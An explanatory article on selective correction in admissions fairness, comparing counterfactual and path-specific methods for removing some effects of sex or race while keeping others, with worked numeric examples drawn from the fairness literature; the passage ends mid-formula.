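# Selective correction in affirmative action: which effects of sex or race an admissions method should remove

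## Correcting some effects of sex or race and leaving others

Selective correction is an approach to university admissions that removes some effects of an applicant's sex or race on the decision and keeps others. It comes from research on fairness in automated decisions, in which statisticians and computer scientists train a program on past decisions and then adjust its predictions. An admissions officer can also correct selectively without a computer, for example by adding a few points to women's mathematics scores but making no adjustment for the fact that fewer women apply for engineering.

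Wang, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions*, developed such adjustments using an admissions example in which women have less access to test preparation than men and so score lower on the admissions test. Past decisions also favoured men over women with the same score. The data are simulated, so the researchers chose the size of the score gap rather than measuring it at a university.

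Two of the simulated applicants, a woman and a man, both score 85. A program that imitates the past decisions gives the woman a 67% chance of admission and the man 84%. Averaging sex out of the prediction brings both to 77%, which is the paper's version of equal opportunity. Its version of affirmative action also corrects the scores for unequal preparation, and puts the woman at 78% and the man at 76%. So nearly all of the movement comes from disregarding sex itself, and correcting the scores opens a gap of only two points the other way. (A larger gap in preparation would make for a larger correction.)

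Women and men may differ in more than preparation. At the end of their description of the method, Wang, Sridhar and Blei propose that a university could correct the test scores and still let "interests and other abilities" differ between the sexes. They give no rule for choosing which differences to correct. The title of the journal version, *Adjusting Machine Learning Decisions for Equal Opportunity and Counterfactual Fairness* (2023), no longer includes "affirmative action", and the abstract instead uses "counterfactual fairness", a standard that allows no effect of sex to remain.

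### The causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. The graph for the admissions case, with interests included, has four variables: sex, test score, intended subject and the decision. Sex is the protected attribute, meaning the group membership at issue. The test score and intended subject are attributes, meaning anything else the university records about an applicant.

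A path is a chain of arrows along which sex affects the decision. One path runs from sex through the test score to the decision, because women get less preparation, score lower, and so lose places. Another runs through the intended subject, because women and men apply for different subjects and some subjects have more room than others. The score and the subject are mediators because they lie on paths between sex and the decision, and the effects that pass through them are indirect effects. An arrow straight from sex to the decision represents the direct effect, which occurs when a committee prefers a man to a woman with the same score and subject.

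An attribute or path is admissible if the university allows sex to affect the decision through it. Papers also call this "resolving", "explanatory" or "business necessity", with roughly the same meaning. The shape of the graph doesn't determine which paths are admissible, and the user of Wang, Sridhar and Blei's method has to supply the graph.

### What a counterfactual score is

To correct a score, the university needs its counterfactual value, which is the score the applicant would have had, according to the causal model, if she had belonged to the other sex. Nobody observes this score, so the university has to infer it.

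Suppose women in the records average 80 points and men 84, and in the university's model the whole difference comes from preparation. A woman who scores 85 has the 80 points typical of women plus 5 of her own. The method keeps the 5 and replaces the 80 with 84, which gives her 89. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues describe the general procedure in three steps in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). Abduction infers from the applicant's record whatever is individual to her, such as talent or effort. Action changes her sex in the model. Prediction calculates her new score from the changed sex and the individual traits inferred in the first step.

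The correction is limited because it starts from a group difference. A woman whose parents paid for a year of coaching gets the same four points as a woman who had none, unless the records include coaching and the model uses that information.

An admissions method that corrects women's scores has to use information about applicants' sex. Leaving sex off the application form would end its direct effect, but women's scores would stay lower. Kusner and colleagues work through a simple linear model in which a predictor that uses only the affected attribute passes on the effect of group membership, while one that also uses group membership can cancel that effect.

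An older worry is that the phrase "if she had been a man" has no clear meaning. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, recall the slogan "no causation without manipulation". The reasoning is that nobody can change a person's race or sex and watch what happens, so it is unclear what the change would consist of. Some researchers avoid this problem by changing only what the decision-maker perceives, such as the name on a job application. Kusner and colleagues answer that changing someone's sex in a model is shorthand for many smaller changes, some of them feasible one at a time. This answer works better for preparation than for interests, because the smaller change in preparation is easy to state (giving her the coaching that men get), whereas for interests it might be a different childhood, and it is much less clear what the applicant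 would then be like.

### No correction, full correction and selective correction

Full correction removes every effect of the protected attribute from the decision. Kusner and colleagues require this when they define a decision as fair if it would be the same had the person belonged to a different group. Selective correction removes only the effects that run through certain attributes or paths. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) presents a selective method that replaces only the attributes that sex affects along an unfair path, while preserving whatever in them is individual to the applicant.

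The difference appears when the example includes applicants' interests. Suppose the committee has already stopped favouring either sex directly, and the university has spare places in engineering, so applying for engineering is worth six extra points. A woman with a score of 85 applies for literature. According to the model, as a man she would have scored 89 and had an even chance of applying for engineering, which is worth three points on average. The table compares her with two men who also score 85. Men are the reference, so their totals do not change.

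| Policy | Woman, literature | Man, literature | Man, engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 85 | 85 | 91 |
| Full correction | 92 | 85 | 91 |
| Selective correction (score only) | 89 | 85 | 91 |

Without correction, the woman ties with the man who wants the same subject, although according to the model she did more with less preparation. Selective correction puts her four points ahead of him and leaves her two points behind the engineer, who has an advantage because he wants a subject with empty places. Full correction puts her ahead of both, but three of her points then come from an engineering application she never made, and they help her get into literature. This result is odd enough to explain why someone would want to leave interests uncorrected. It seems less odd if teachers had talked her out of engineering, though even then the points do not get her a place in engineering.

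Using men as the reference is a convenience. A method that uses the average of the two sexes would raise the women less and lower the men. This is consistent with the man's drop from 77% to 76% in Wang, Sridhar and Blei's simulation.

Selective correction can also keep the direct path. Nilforoshan and colleagues give the example of a committee that deliberately considers race under an affirmative action policy while guarding against any influence of race through cultural bias in the test.

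Chile provides a similar case with real applicants. University programmes there rank students by a weighted sum of national exam scores and school grades, with typically 60–80% of the weight on the exams. Li and Mourifié (2025), in *Robust Counterfactuals in Centralized Schools Choice Systems*, report that men score higher on most of the exams and women tend to have higher grades. They calculated that judging each exam score against the scores of the same sex could narrow the gap between men and women in admissions to science, technology, engineering and mathematics, with larger effects near the top of the score distribution. Students would still get places only from their own ranked lists of programmes, so the policy would correct exam scores but not preferences. It would also leave women's advantage in grades. A full correction would adjust grades too, and women would lose some of what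 they gained on the exams.

### Fact, value and method

The choice between 89 and 92 points for the same woman depends on what causes the difference between the sexes, whether that difference may count, and whether the university can isolate its effect.

The cause of the difference is a question of fact. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (Suk, 2026), a commentary on fairness in testing, separates finding a gap from explaining it, and points out that statistical association cannot reveal the mechanism even with unlimited data. The four points in the example could come from coaching, or from girls taking fewer mathematics courses because they prefer other subjects. In the second case, a university that corrects the score unintentionally corrects for interests.

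There may also be no gap to correct. Kusner and colleagues fitted a model to a survey of 21,790 American law students and found almost no link between sex and scores on the law school entrance exam, so a correction by sex would hardly have changed those scores. Law schools had already admitted these students, so the pattern may differ among all applicants. The Chilean exams do show a gap, so a university has to check whether there is one among its own applicants.

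Whether a difference may count is a question of value, and people who agree on the causal graph can still answer it differently. Kusner and colleagues discuss women applying to more competitive courses, using the Berkeley admissions of the 1970s, and accept the resulting gap if the choice is "under the control of the applicant". Oneto and Chiappa (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, use a graph of the same shape but suppose that social discouragement keeps women out of certain departments, and they treat the path through department choice as unfair. The disagreement is partly factual, because it matters how much pressure women faced. But someone who knew how much they faced could still hold that a university should take applicants' stated wishes as they come.

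Oneto and Chiappa add that a path may be only partly fair, and that a dataset alone may not be enough to determine how fair it is. Suk argues that before anyone relies on such an analysis, the graph must be accurate and the permitted paths must be justified by substantive and normative judgment. Recent technical papers mostly leave this judgment to others. According to *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026), path-specific fairness lets institutions decide which paths are admissible. *PopResume* (2026), a test of programs that screen job applicants, divides mediators into job-relevant qualifications and stand-ins for demographic group. A footnote adds that the moral interpretation of these paths depends on legal and social context.

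Suppose a university has settled both matters, and has decided that unequal coaching should not count and that interests should. It still has to isolate the effect of coaching, which is a question of method, and several things can get in the way:

- The score may mix effects that the university wants to treat differently. Nilforoshan and colleagues draw a graph in which race affects schooling, and schooling affects both real readiness for college and the test score. A committee might accept the influence of race that comes through readiness and reject the part that comes through access to test coaching, but it sees one number for both.
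- A variable missing from the records may affect both the score and the decision. Teachers' letters could do this: if strong letters go to high scorers and also help them get in, the records make the score look more influential than it is. Chiappa and Gillam explain that simple methods such as regression then cannot recover the effect. A model that includes the missing variable might, at the price of further assumptions.
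- Preparation and interests may influence each other. A girl who likes physics takes more mathematics, and a girl who has had good mathematics teaching may come to like physics. *PopResume* meets the same problem with its two kinds of mediator, finds no unique order in which to change them, and averages over both orders. This produces a definite figure without establishing which influence came first.

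Stronger assumptions can fill such gaps. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), which also allows exceptions for business necessity, notes that the data do not always determine the effect along a chosen path. Where its general conditions fail, it assumes that people keep their rank: a woman in the top tenth of comparable women would have been in the top tenth of comparable men. This assumption is reasonable but hard to check. Kusner and colleagues go further and call counterfactual assumptions generally unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many models fit the same observations. For example, a model in which every woman would score four points higher as a man can produce the same spread of scores within each sex as a model in which some women would gain ten points and others fewer.

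Different evidence bears on each question. Admissions records can show at which stage a gap arises, and measurements of coaching, course-taking and stated preferences can help explain it. Moral argument bears on which differences may count. Surveys measure which corrections people find fair, which is evidence about acceptance but only indirect evidence about fairness. The law limits what a university may do, whatever it concludes. A proof can establish when the records determine an effect, and a simulation can test a correction against effects that the researcher specified in advance. For example, Wang, Sridhar and Blei's simulation can confirm that their method removes a gap they created, but a real university would have to study its own applicants to find out whether it has such a gap and where it comes from.

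## How a method corrects one attribute and leaves another

### From a fitted predictor to a corrected score

The algorithm in *Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions* starts from a predictor already trained on past admissions. The predictor takes an applicant's sex and test score and estimates the chance that past committees would have admitted her. The algorithm only changes the predictor's inputs and averages its outputs, without retraining it.

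The averaging over sex comes first. The algorithm runs each applicant through the predictor twice with the same score, once as a woman and once as a man, and averages the two results, weighted by the shares of women and men among the applicants. This is the "equal opportunity" predictor. In the simulation, this step gave the woman and the man the same 77%. (That was nearer to his original chance than to hers, as it will be when men are the majority.)

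The "affirmative action" predictor also replaces the score. Write s for the applicant's sex, a for her score and g(s) for the average score of her sex. For each sex s′, the algorithm calculates a counterfactual score:

a′ = g(s′) + (a − g(s))

The part in brackets is the applicant's own part of the score, like the 5 points that the woman with 85 kept when her score became 89. For her own sex, the formula returns her actual score. The algorithm then puts each a′ into the equal opportunity predictor and averages the results over s′. (The last line of the printed algorithm has a where only a′ makes sense. Followed literally, it would leave the score uncorrected.)

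Three invented applicants show how the two predictors differ. Women again average 80 points and men 84. Suppose half of all applicants are women and past committees in effect added three points for being a man. A is a woman with 85 points, B is a man with 85, and C is a man with 89.

| Applicant | Past committees | Equal opportunity | Affirmative action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (woman, 85) | 85 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
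| B (man, 85) | 88 | 86.5 | 84.5 |
| C (man, 89) | 92 | 90.5 | 88.5 |

A ties with B under equal opportunity because they have the same score. Under affirmative action, she ties with C because each is five points above the average for their sex. B ranks below both because he is only one point above the average for men.

In the 2023 version, Wang and colleagues use the name "equal counterfactual opportunity" for a standard that requires the decision to have the same counterfactual distribution for every value of the protected attribute. They still adjust a predictor after training.

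When there are several attributes, a university can run the replacement step on some and skip it for others. Selective correction therefore needs hardly any new mathematics, at least when the attributes do not affect one another.

### Correcting the score but not the interest

Suppose a university records each applicant's test score and interest in the subject, the latter on a ten-point scale. Half the applicants are women. Women average 60 on the test and 4 for interest, while men average 68 and 6. The university ranks applicants by an index, the test score plus three times the interest rating. The index does not include sex, so sex has no direct effect on it to remove by averaging.

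Suppose a woman has a test score of 66 and an interest of 5, and a man has a score of 70 and an interest of 6.5. She is six points above the women's average on the test, so as a man she would have scored 74. Her corrected score is the average of 66 and 74, which is 70. He would have scored 62 as a woman, so his corrected score is 66. The same calculation changes her interest from 5 to 6 and his from 6.5 to 5.5.

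| Correction | Woman's index | Man's index | Gap between group averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 89.5 | 14 |
| Score only | 85 | 85.5 | 6 |
| Score and interest | 88 | 82.5 | 0 |

Without correction, the man leads by 8.5 points. Correcting only the score removes the eight points that the test contributes to the gap between the men's and women's averages but leaves the six that come from interest, so he still leads by half a point. Correcting both puts the woman ahead by 5.5 points, because the university is then comparing each applicant with others of the same sex. She is nine points above the women's average index, and he is 3.5 above the men's.

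Using men as the reference, instead of the average of the two sexes, would give totals of 89 and 89.5 when only the score changes. Both are four points higher than in the table, so the ranking is the same. Changing the reference never affects the ranking when the index is a simple sum, because it adds the same amount to everyone's total. The choice of reference can still matter if the university admits everyone above a fixed mark. With a cut-off of 88, both applicants get in if men are the reference, and neither does under averaging.

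The half-point lead depends on the assumption that a woman six points above the women's average would also have been six points above the men's. Suppose instead that the women's scores have a standard deviation of 5 and the men's 10, both follow a bell curve, and applicants keep their rank rather than their distance from the average in points. She would then have scored 80 as a man instead of 66, and he would have scored 61 as a woman instead of 70. Correcting only the score now gives her 88 and him 85, so she gets the place instead of him, even though the university is still correcting the same attribute.

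### When preparation also changes interest

So far sex has affected the score and the interest separately. Now suppose that interest rises by 0.125 points for every point on the test, and that men have one more point of interest for other reasons. (The score stands in here for the preparation behind it, which is what actually affects interest.) The eight-point difference in scores then accounts for one of the two points of difference in interest. All the averages and both applicants' records are unchanged.

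Sex now affects the index through three paths. The path through the score alone contributes 8 of the 14 points in the gap. The path through the score and then interest contributes 3, and the path through interest alone contributes 3.

A university that wants to correct for preparation and leave interests alone now has two options. It can correct the score and take each applicant's interest as recorded, which gives the woman an index of 85 and the man 85.5, as before. Or it can also correct for the effect of preparation on interest. The woman's score rises by four points, so her interest rises by half a point and her index becomes 86.5. The man's score falls by four points, so his interest falls by half a point and his index becomes 84. The gap between the group averages shrinks to 3, and the woman is now ahead of the man.

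Choosing which attributes to correct is therefore different from choosing which paths to correct. Interest is a single column in the records, but it reflects two effects of sex, and a university that keeps or corrects the whole column cannot separate them. Neither option is clearly what "leave interests alone" means. If the aim is to respect what applicants want, it is strange to credit a woman with more interest than she reports. If the aim is to keep her from losing out through worse preparation, correcting only her score leaves the part of the loss that comes through her interest.

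The direction of the effect between preparation and interest also matters. Suppose interest affects preparation instead, because students who like the subject practise more. Each point of interest adds two points on the test, and men get another four points from better preparation. Four of the eight points between the sexes on the test now come from interest, so a university that wants to leave the effects of interest alone should remove only the other four. That gives the woman 83 and the man 87.5, with a gap of 10 between the groups. She is now 4.5 points behind him, whereas the same policy put her 2.5 points ahead when preparation affected interest. The group averages are the same in both cases, so the university cannot tell from them which is true.

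### Labelling attributes

Papers from 2017 and 2018 introduced several ways to state which effects a method should remove. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) called an admissible attribute a "resolving variable". They used "proxy" for an attribute that stands in for the protected one and should not affect the decision, such as an applicant's first name.

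The labels "resolving variable" and "proxy" go with opposite defaults, which Kilbertus and colleagues call the skeptic and benevolent viewpoints. Under the skeptic viewpoint, every path from sex to the decision is a problem unless it passes through a resolving variable, while under the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. The default matters most for attributes that nobody has discussed. If a university starts recording applicants' hobbies without labeling them, it corrects for any difference between the sexes if it takes the skeptic viewpoint and leaves the difference in if it takes the benevolent one.

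The defaults can also lead to different treatment of a path when the university has discussed the attributes on it. Suppose, in the earlier case where preparation affects interest, that the university objects to the difference in scores and accepts the difference in interest. A skeptic would label interest as resolving, so the path through the score and then interest stays, and the applicants get 85 and 85.5. A benevolent university would label the score as a proxy, so the same path becomes a problem.

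A test score makes a poor proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues say a predictor avoids proxy discrimination if setting the proxy to different values would not change the distribution of predictions. This makes sense for a name, but for a score it means that doing better on the test must not help anyone, including a woman who did better than other women. In their linear model, the predictor meets this requirement by subtracting the proxy's contribution to the other attribute. Here that means ranking applicants by 3 × (interest − 0.125 × score), so between two applicants with equal interest, the one with the lower score ranks higher. Two methods can leave the same gap between the sexes and admit different people. The group averages differ by 3 points under this method, as they did when the university followed the effects of preparation, but that method put the woman ahead by 2.5 points and this one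 puts the man ahead by 3.

Kilbertus and colleagues also show that a skeptic's predictor can remove too much when it cannot use the protected attribute. In their graph, the resolving variable affects the other attribute, as when interest affects preparation. The score then carries one effect of sex that the university accepts, because it came through interest, and another that it rejects. With sex as an input, the predictor can cancel the rejected effect and keep the accepted one. Without that input, the obvious solution is to leave out the score, which removes both effects.

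Judging every path separately would be more complete, as Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge, but they call it "tedious in practice". The number of paths does grow quickly. With two attributes, one of which affects the other, there are four paths from sex to the decision, including the direct one. Each further attribute doubles the number if all the earlier ones can affect it, so ten attributes would mean judging 1,024 paths, compared with ten labels if each attribute is labelled once.

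*Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2026) extends the labelling approach. It builds on a rule called justifiable fairness, under which the user sorts attributes into admissible and inadmissible. Once the admissible attributes are fixed, changing the protected attribute must not change the decision. A program can satisfy this rule by altering the training data until no inadmissible attribute directly affects the outcome. In the worked example, a university that declares the score inadmissible would rank applicants by interest alone, so the woman would get no credit for scoring six points above the average for women.

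The researchers illustrate their response to this problem with scholarships. Students from richer families have better preparation and can take the test repeatedly, so a university might treat scores as inadmissible. But a high score from a poor student may show resilience, which predicts success but isn't recorded. The researchers' program, LatentPre, adds to the model an unobserved attribute that affects both scores and later success, is independent of family background, and must be estimated from the data. It plays roughly the same role as a − g(s) in the simpler formula, because it keeps some of the score that group membership does not explain. The attribute may not be resilience, since an unusually good teacher could produce the same pattern.

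Zheng and colleagues also consider attributes that even experts cannot classify. In lending, a postcode may reflect racial segregation, but it may also indicate that the town's only large factory is about to close. Their program blocks the direct influence of the postcode and tries to keep the information about the local economy through another unobserved attribute. In admissions, an applicant's intended subject could be a similar case, since it may reflect both what her teachers said girls are good at and what she will work hard at. The technique could remove the first influence and keep the second, but only if the second is independent of sex.

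### Choosing paths

In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2018) define discrimination as an effect of the protected attribute along "disallowed" paths. They call the choice of paths a "domain specific issue" and give the example of a physical fitness test. If men do better on it, the path from sex through the test to a hiring decision may be acceptable for construction workers and discriminatory for accountants. A university could likewise accept the effect of a mathematics score on admission to engineering and reject it for literature.

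To measure the effect along one path, a researcher has to imagine that the applicant is a man along that path and a woman along all others. Nabi and Shpitser use smoking to show how this is possible. A smoker takes in both nicotine and smoke, but someone who wears a nicotine patch takes in only the nicotine. Similarly, a model can give the woman in the example a man's preparation without giving her a man's extra point of interest. Her score becomes 74, her interest rises from 5 to 6 in response, and her index is 92. The man's index stays at 89.5 because men are the reference here, so she is again 2.5 points ahead.

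Nabi and Shpitser then look for a hypothetical "fair world", a probability distribution as close as possible to the one that produced the records, but with the disallowed effect removed or kept within limits that the user sets. A university could, for example, accept a remaining effect of one point. But new applicants still come from the actual world, and their scores still contain the unwanted effect. According to Chiappa and Gillam, Nabi and Shpitser's method handles this by averaging over every attribute that the protected attribute affects along an unfair path. In the example, those are the score and the interest, so the university would have no way to distinguish one woman from another.

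Chiappa and Gillam's own method avoids this loss. They work through a linear model in which sex affects two attributes, and the first of these also affects the second. The effect of sex on the first attribute is unfair, and its separate effect on the second is fair. The method estimates what is individual to the applicant in each attribute, removes the unfair effect on the first, and recalculates the second from the corrected value. This is the same structure as preparation and interest. The difference to remove is the effect of sex on the score, multiplied by everything that a point on the test is worth:

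8 × (1 + 0.125 × 3) = 11

The 1 is the point itself, and 0.125 × 3 is what that point adds through interest. Subtracting 11 from the original gap of 14 leaves 3. The user doesn't have to judge the arrow from preparation to interest separately. As Chiappa and Gillam point out, that kind of link carries unfairness only because the effect of sex on the first attribute was unfair. The user judges the arrows that leave sex, and the method treats their later effects the same way. This takes far fewer decisions than judging every path, but it rules out some combinations. For example, a university could not object to the effect of preparation on scores and accept its effect on interest.

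In a supplement to their paper, Kusner and colleagues add a selective version of counterfactual fairness, which they call path-dependent counterfactual fairness. Despite its name, it corrects whole attributes rather than individual paths. The user lists the unfair paths. When the model changes the applicant's sex, any attribute that lies on none of those paths keeps its actual value, and everything else changes. If applicants' choice of course is on no unfair path, the university can use it as it stands. But in the case where preparation affects interest, a university that lists both paths through the score has put interest on an unfair path. Interest then changes for every reason that sex affects it, including the one the university had accepted, so the method makes a full correction.

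The table shows what happens to each path when preparation affects interest. All the paths start from sex and end at the index.

| How the university states its choice | Through score alone | Through score, then interest | Through interest alone | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest is resolving, or admissible | Removed | Kept | Kept | 6 |
| The effect of sex on the score is unfair | Removed | Removed | Kept | 3 |
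| Both paths through the score are unfair, in the path-dependent definition | Removed | Removed | Removed | 0 |

A committee could easily mistake the three rows for the same policy, because all three are based on an objection to unequal preparation and not to women and men having different interests. But the woman is half a point behind in the first row, 2.5 points ahead in the second and 5.5 points ahead in the third. A university that adopts one of these methods would do well to test it on a few invented applicants before using it on real ones.

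### Imagining a world without the effects

In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) start from the world that the university would like decisions to reflect, a "fictitious, normatively desired" world in which protected attributes have no causal effects. Nobody can collect data from that world, so they approximate it by changing the attributes in the real records, which they call warping. They then train and evaluate the predictor on the warped data.

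Bothmann and colleagues begin with Aristotle's principle that one should treat equals equally and unequals unequally. People differ in many ways, so someone has to decide which differences count for the task. The paper divides this decision into three questions: what makes a person deserving in this task, which attributes are protected, and how treatment should depend on desert. A university might answer that test scores and interest make an applicant deserving, that sex is protected, and that the most deserving applicants get places until the course is full.

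Bothmann and colleagues suggest that society "may take responsibility" for the consequences of sex and keep them out of the decision. In their criminal justice example, ethnicity can affect education and where people live, which can both affect reoffending. But ethnicity is never the only cause of someone's education, so people have to negotiate who is responsible for what. Choosing whether to correct for preparation or interests is therefore a question of responsibility. A university that corrects scores for unequal teaching but leaves interests alone takes responsibility for the teaching and treats the interests as the applicant's own.

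Bothmann and colleagues use "affirmative action" to mean invoking a protected attribute to justify better treatment, which they distinguish from ignoring the attribute and its consequences. The 2019 algorithm's "affirmative action" predictor is closer to the latter, because it gives a woman points to undo an effect of her sex, not for being a woman. An applicant who loses a place may not find this difference persuasive, but it affects what the university has to justify.

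In its basic form, the desired world calls for full correction, so that both groups have the same chance of a good outcome. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, 2025) uses this form and explains that it is reasonable if one presumes that the differences in the real world come entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection. Some universities might accept that presumption for test scores, but it is much stronger for interests, because it implies that women and men would want the same things in the same proportions if nobody had treated them differently. Leininger and colleagues mention that the original framework also has a version with admissible paths, and they call the extension "straightforward", provided that suitable methods for changing the data are available.

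In *Privilege Scores*, Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues (2025) use the desired world to measure how much each effect matters. A privilege score is the difference between a person's predicted chance in the real world and in the world without effects of the protected attribute. To divide this difference among the arrows that leave the protected attribute, they remove the arrows one at a time, in every possible order, and average the changes. A university that has not yet decided what to correct can use this to see how much depends on each decision.

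The paper's example is an invented mortgage applicant called Amina. The bank predicts a 30% chance that she will repay, against 97% in the desired world. Of the 67-point gap, 25 points come from her not having a degree in science or engineering, 12 from her not having a leadership job, and 30 from using a predictor trained on real-world data. The bank could reply that career choices are a legitimate reason for a lower prediction, and Amina could accept that but still object to the rest of the gap. The calculation lets them argue about specific parts of the gap, but it doesn't settle who is right.

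Amina's degree also shows why it is awkward to correct a choice. She either has a science degree or does not, but in the desired world her value for it is 0.6. A corrected test score is still a score that somebody could get, but nobody can have 0.6 of a degree, so the corrected value of a choice is better read as a probability.

The researchers also applied the method to records of 22,407 American law students, with race as the protected attribute and passing the bar exam as the outcome. On average, Black students' predicted chance of passing was 14.9 percentage points lower than it would be in the desired world. The path through the law school entrance exam accounted for 11.1 points and that through undergraduate grades for only 2.2. The researchers conclude that policies for racial equality should aim to equalise entrance exam scores. That is plausible if the exam measures preparation that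 students also need for the bar. If it partly measures skill at taking entrance exams, coaching could equalise scores without much narrowing the gap in passing.

This analysis assumes, for a practical reason, that grades and exam scores do not affect each other. In an appendix, the researchers discuss a graph in which gender affects income both directly and through career choice. To separate the two effects, a program has to correct income for one and leave the other in place, which they call partial warping. They report that current tools could not fully do this without further development, so they used only examples that did not need it. The case where preparation affects interest has the same structure. With those tools, a university could have produced the full correction of 88 and 82.5, but would have needed extra work to get the 86.5 and 84 that follow from correcting preparation alone.

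## What proofs and simulations show about the choice

### What the records cannot settle

A university that wants to correct for preparation but not for interests may be unable to tell how much of the score gap comes from each, even with complete records of every applicant.

In the earlier example, women averaged 60 on the test and 4 for interest, and men averaged 68 and 6. These averages could have arisen whether interest affects the score or the score affects interest. The table gives one set of numbers for each direction.

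| | Interest affects the score | The score affects interest |
|---|---|---|
| Men's advantage from other causes | 2 points of interest | 8 points on the test and 0.72 points of interest |
| Effect of one attribute on the other | Each point of interest adds 4 points on the test | Each point on the test adds 0.16 points of interest |
| Individual variation (standard deviation) | 1 in interest, 3 in the score | 5 in the score, 0.6 in interest |

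If the individual variation follows a bell curve, both columns produce exactly the same records, with the same share of women and men at every combination of score and interest. But a university that ranks applicants by score and accepts differences in interest has nothing to correct in the first column and eight points in the second.

Kilbertus and colleagues say that a decision shows unresolved discrimination if the protected attribute affects it along a path that contains no resolving variable. They prove in Theorem 1 that no criterion using only the joint distribution of the records, such as demographic parity, can determine in general whether the most accurate predictor shows unresolved discrimination. This holds even after someone has chosen the resolving variables. The proof uses two graphs from earlier work by Hardt, Price and Srebro that can generate the same data.

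The second column of the table depends on a coincidence. If the 0.72 were any other number, sex would help to predict the scores of applicants with equal interest, which it does not do in the first column. Researchers often assume that such coincidences do not happen, an assumption called faithfulness, and the records then favour the first column. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that exact cancellations arise naturally when someone designs a predictor, because a predictor removes an unwanted effect by cancelling it. Faithfulness also does not help if sex directly affects both score and interest, which seems likely. The records then fit either causal direction between score and interest without any coincidence, and the amount to correct depends on the direction. Outside information could settle the direction, for example if applicants stated their interests years before they took the test.

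Some programs estimate the causal graph from the records. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, ran three of them on the Adult dataset, a standard set of American records for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. PC found a direct arrow from sex to salary and several indirect paths through attributes such as marital status and working hours. GES also found a direct arrow from sex to salary, but no path from race to salary. FCI, which allows for unrecorded common causes, left almost everything undetermined. Among the four attributes of interest (race, sex, age and marital status), it found only one complete path to salary, which started from marital status.

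An organisation that relied on the PC graph would have to decide whether marital status and working hours are admissible. If it relied on the GES graph, it would find no effect of race to correct. Zanna and colleagues do not present the three graphs as equally credible, and they warn that a missing arrow does not prove there is no effect, since the data omit factors such as inherited wealth. Background knowledge can exclude some graphs, such as any in which occupation affects race. But a university that tried only one procedure would not notice how much its conclusion depended on it.

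Even a researcher who knows the graph cannot always calculate the effect of sex or race along chosen paths from the records. Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, state that under their assumptions such an effect is identifiable (can be calculated this way) if and only if the graph contains no "recanting witness" for those paths. A recanting witness is a variable that would have to take two values at once. Suppose the score affects interest, and a university wants to correct a woman's score but keep her interest as it is. The score is then a recanting witness, because it has to be a man's score where it affects the decision and a woman's score where it affects interest.

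Suppose a university admits applicants who have both a high score and a strong interest. Half of women and three-quarters of men score high, and students develop a strong interest if and only if they score high. Now suppose the university instead judges each woman by her actual interest and the score she would have had as a man. If being a man never lowers a score, all the interested women would still score high, so 50% of women would get in. If a woman's score as a man is unrelated to her actual score, only three-quarters of the interested women would score high, so 37.5% of women would get in. The university's records would be the same in both cases, because nobody takes the test both as a woman and as a man.

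The problem does not arise for group averages when the university ranks applicants by a simple sum of score and interest, because it can calculate the average of each part separately. It also does not arise if the university corrects for everything that preparation affects, including interest, because the score then needs only one value. This is a practical reason to correct more, but it does not affect whether the extra correction is fair.

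### From demographic parity to predictive parity

A university that calls a path admissible must still decide how large an effect to allow along it. For computer programs that predict an outcome, such as an applicant's later marks, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) propose a rule in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*. The predictions must show no effect along an inadmissible path, and an effect along an admissible path must be as large in the predictions as in the real outcome.

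The rule connects two standards that usually conflict. Demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of group membership. Predictive parity requires that people with the same prediction have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. A predictor can satisfy both only if the outcome itself is independent of group membership. Plečko and Bareinboim show that the rule gives demographic parity if no path is admissible and predictive parity if every path is. Selective correction, which treats only some paths as admissible, falls between the two.

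Suppose men's later marks are 14 points higher on average, and 3 of those points come from the effect of sex on interest alone. A university that accepts only this path should predict marks that differ by 3 points. If its program gave interest twice its real weight, the predictions would differ by 6 points, which is too much even though the university accepts the path. The rule can also reproduce flaws in the outcome it copies. If interested women get less out of a physics course because they are poorly supervised, the real-world effect of interest includes the effect of poor supervision. If the outcome is a past admission decision, the rule preserves whatever weight earlier committees gave to interest.

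Plečko and Bareinboim tried the rule on criminal records from Broward County, Florida, where courts used a commercial program to predict who would reoffend within two years. Race can affect reoffending through a person's earlier offences and current charge. This path added 5.1 percentage points to actual reoffending among non-White people and 7.7 points to the program's predictions. So the predicted effect was too large whether or not a court accepted the path, though the margins of error overlap slightly. They then built new predictors for four choices of which paths to accept. The predictions came closest to demographic parity when no paths were accepted, and were more accurate and closest to predictive parity when the most paths were accepted.

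A university also has to turn predictions into offers, and this can enlarge an effect that it had accepted. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) gives the example of a company that has hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. A program given only the applicants' sex predicts these chances correctly. If the company then hires everyone whose chance is at least 50%, it hires all the men and none of the women. The paper therefore distinguishes weak business necessity, which permits the real-world difference but not what the cut-off adds, from strong business necessity, which permits both. Universities with limited places always have a cut-off of some kind, so they must also decide whether to accept what it adds.

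It may also be impossible to remove one effect completely and keep another at its real size. Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, prove this for attributes that vary continuously, such as age. Let x be the protected attribute, w an admissible attribute and Y the outcome. A predictor can remove the direct effect of x and reproduce the effect of w if and only if

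∂²E[Y | everything that directly affects Y] / ∂w∂x = 0

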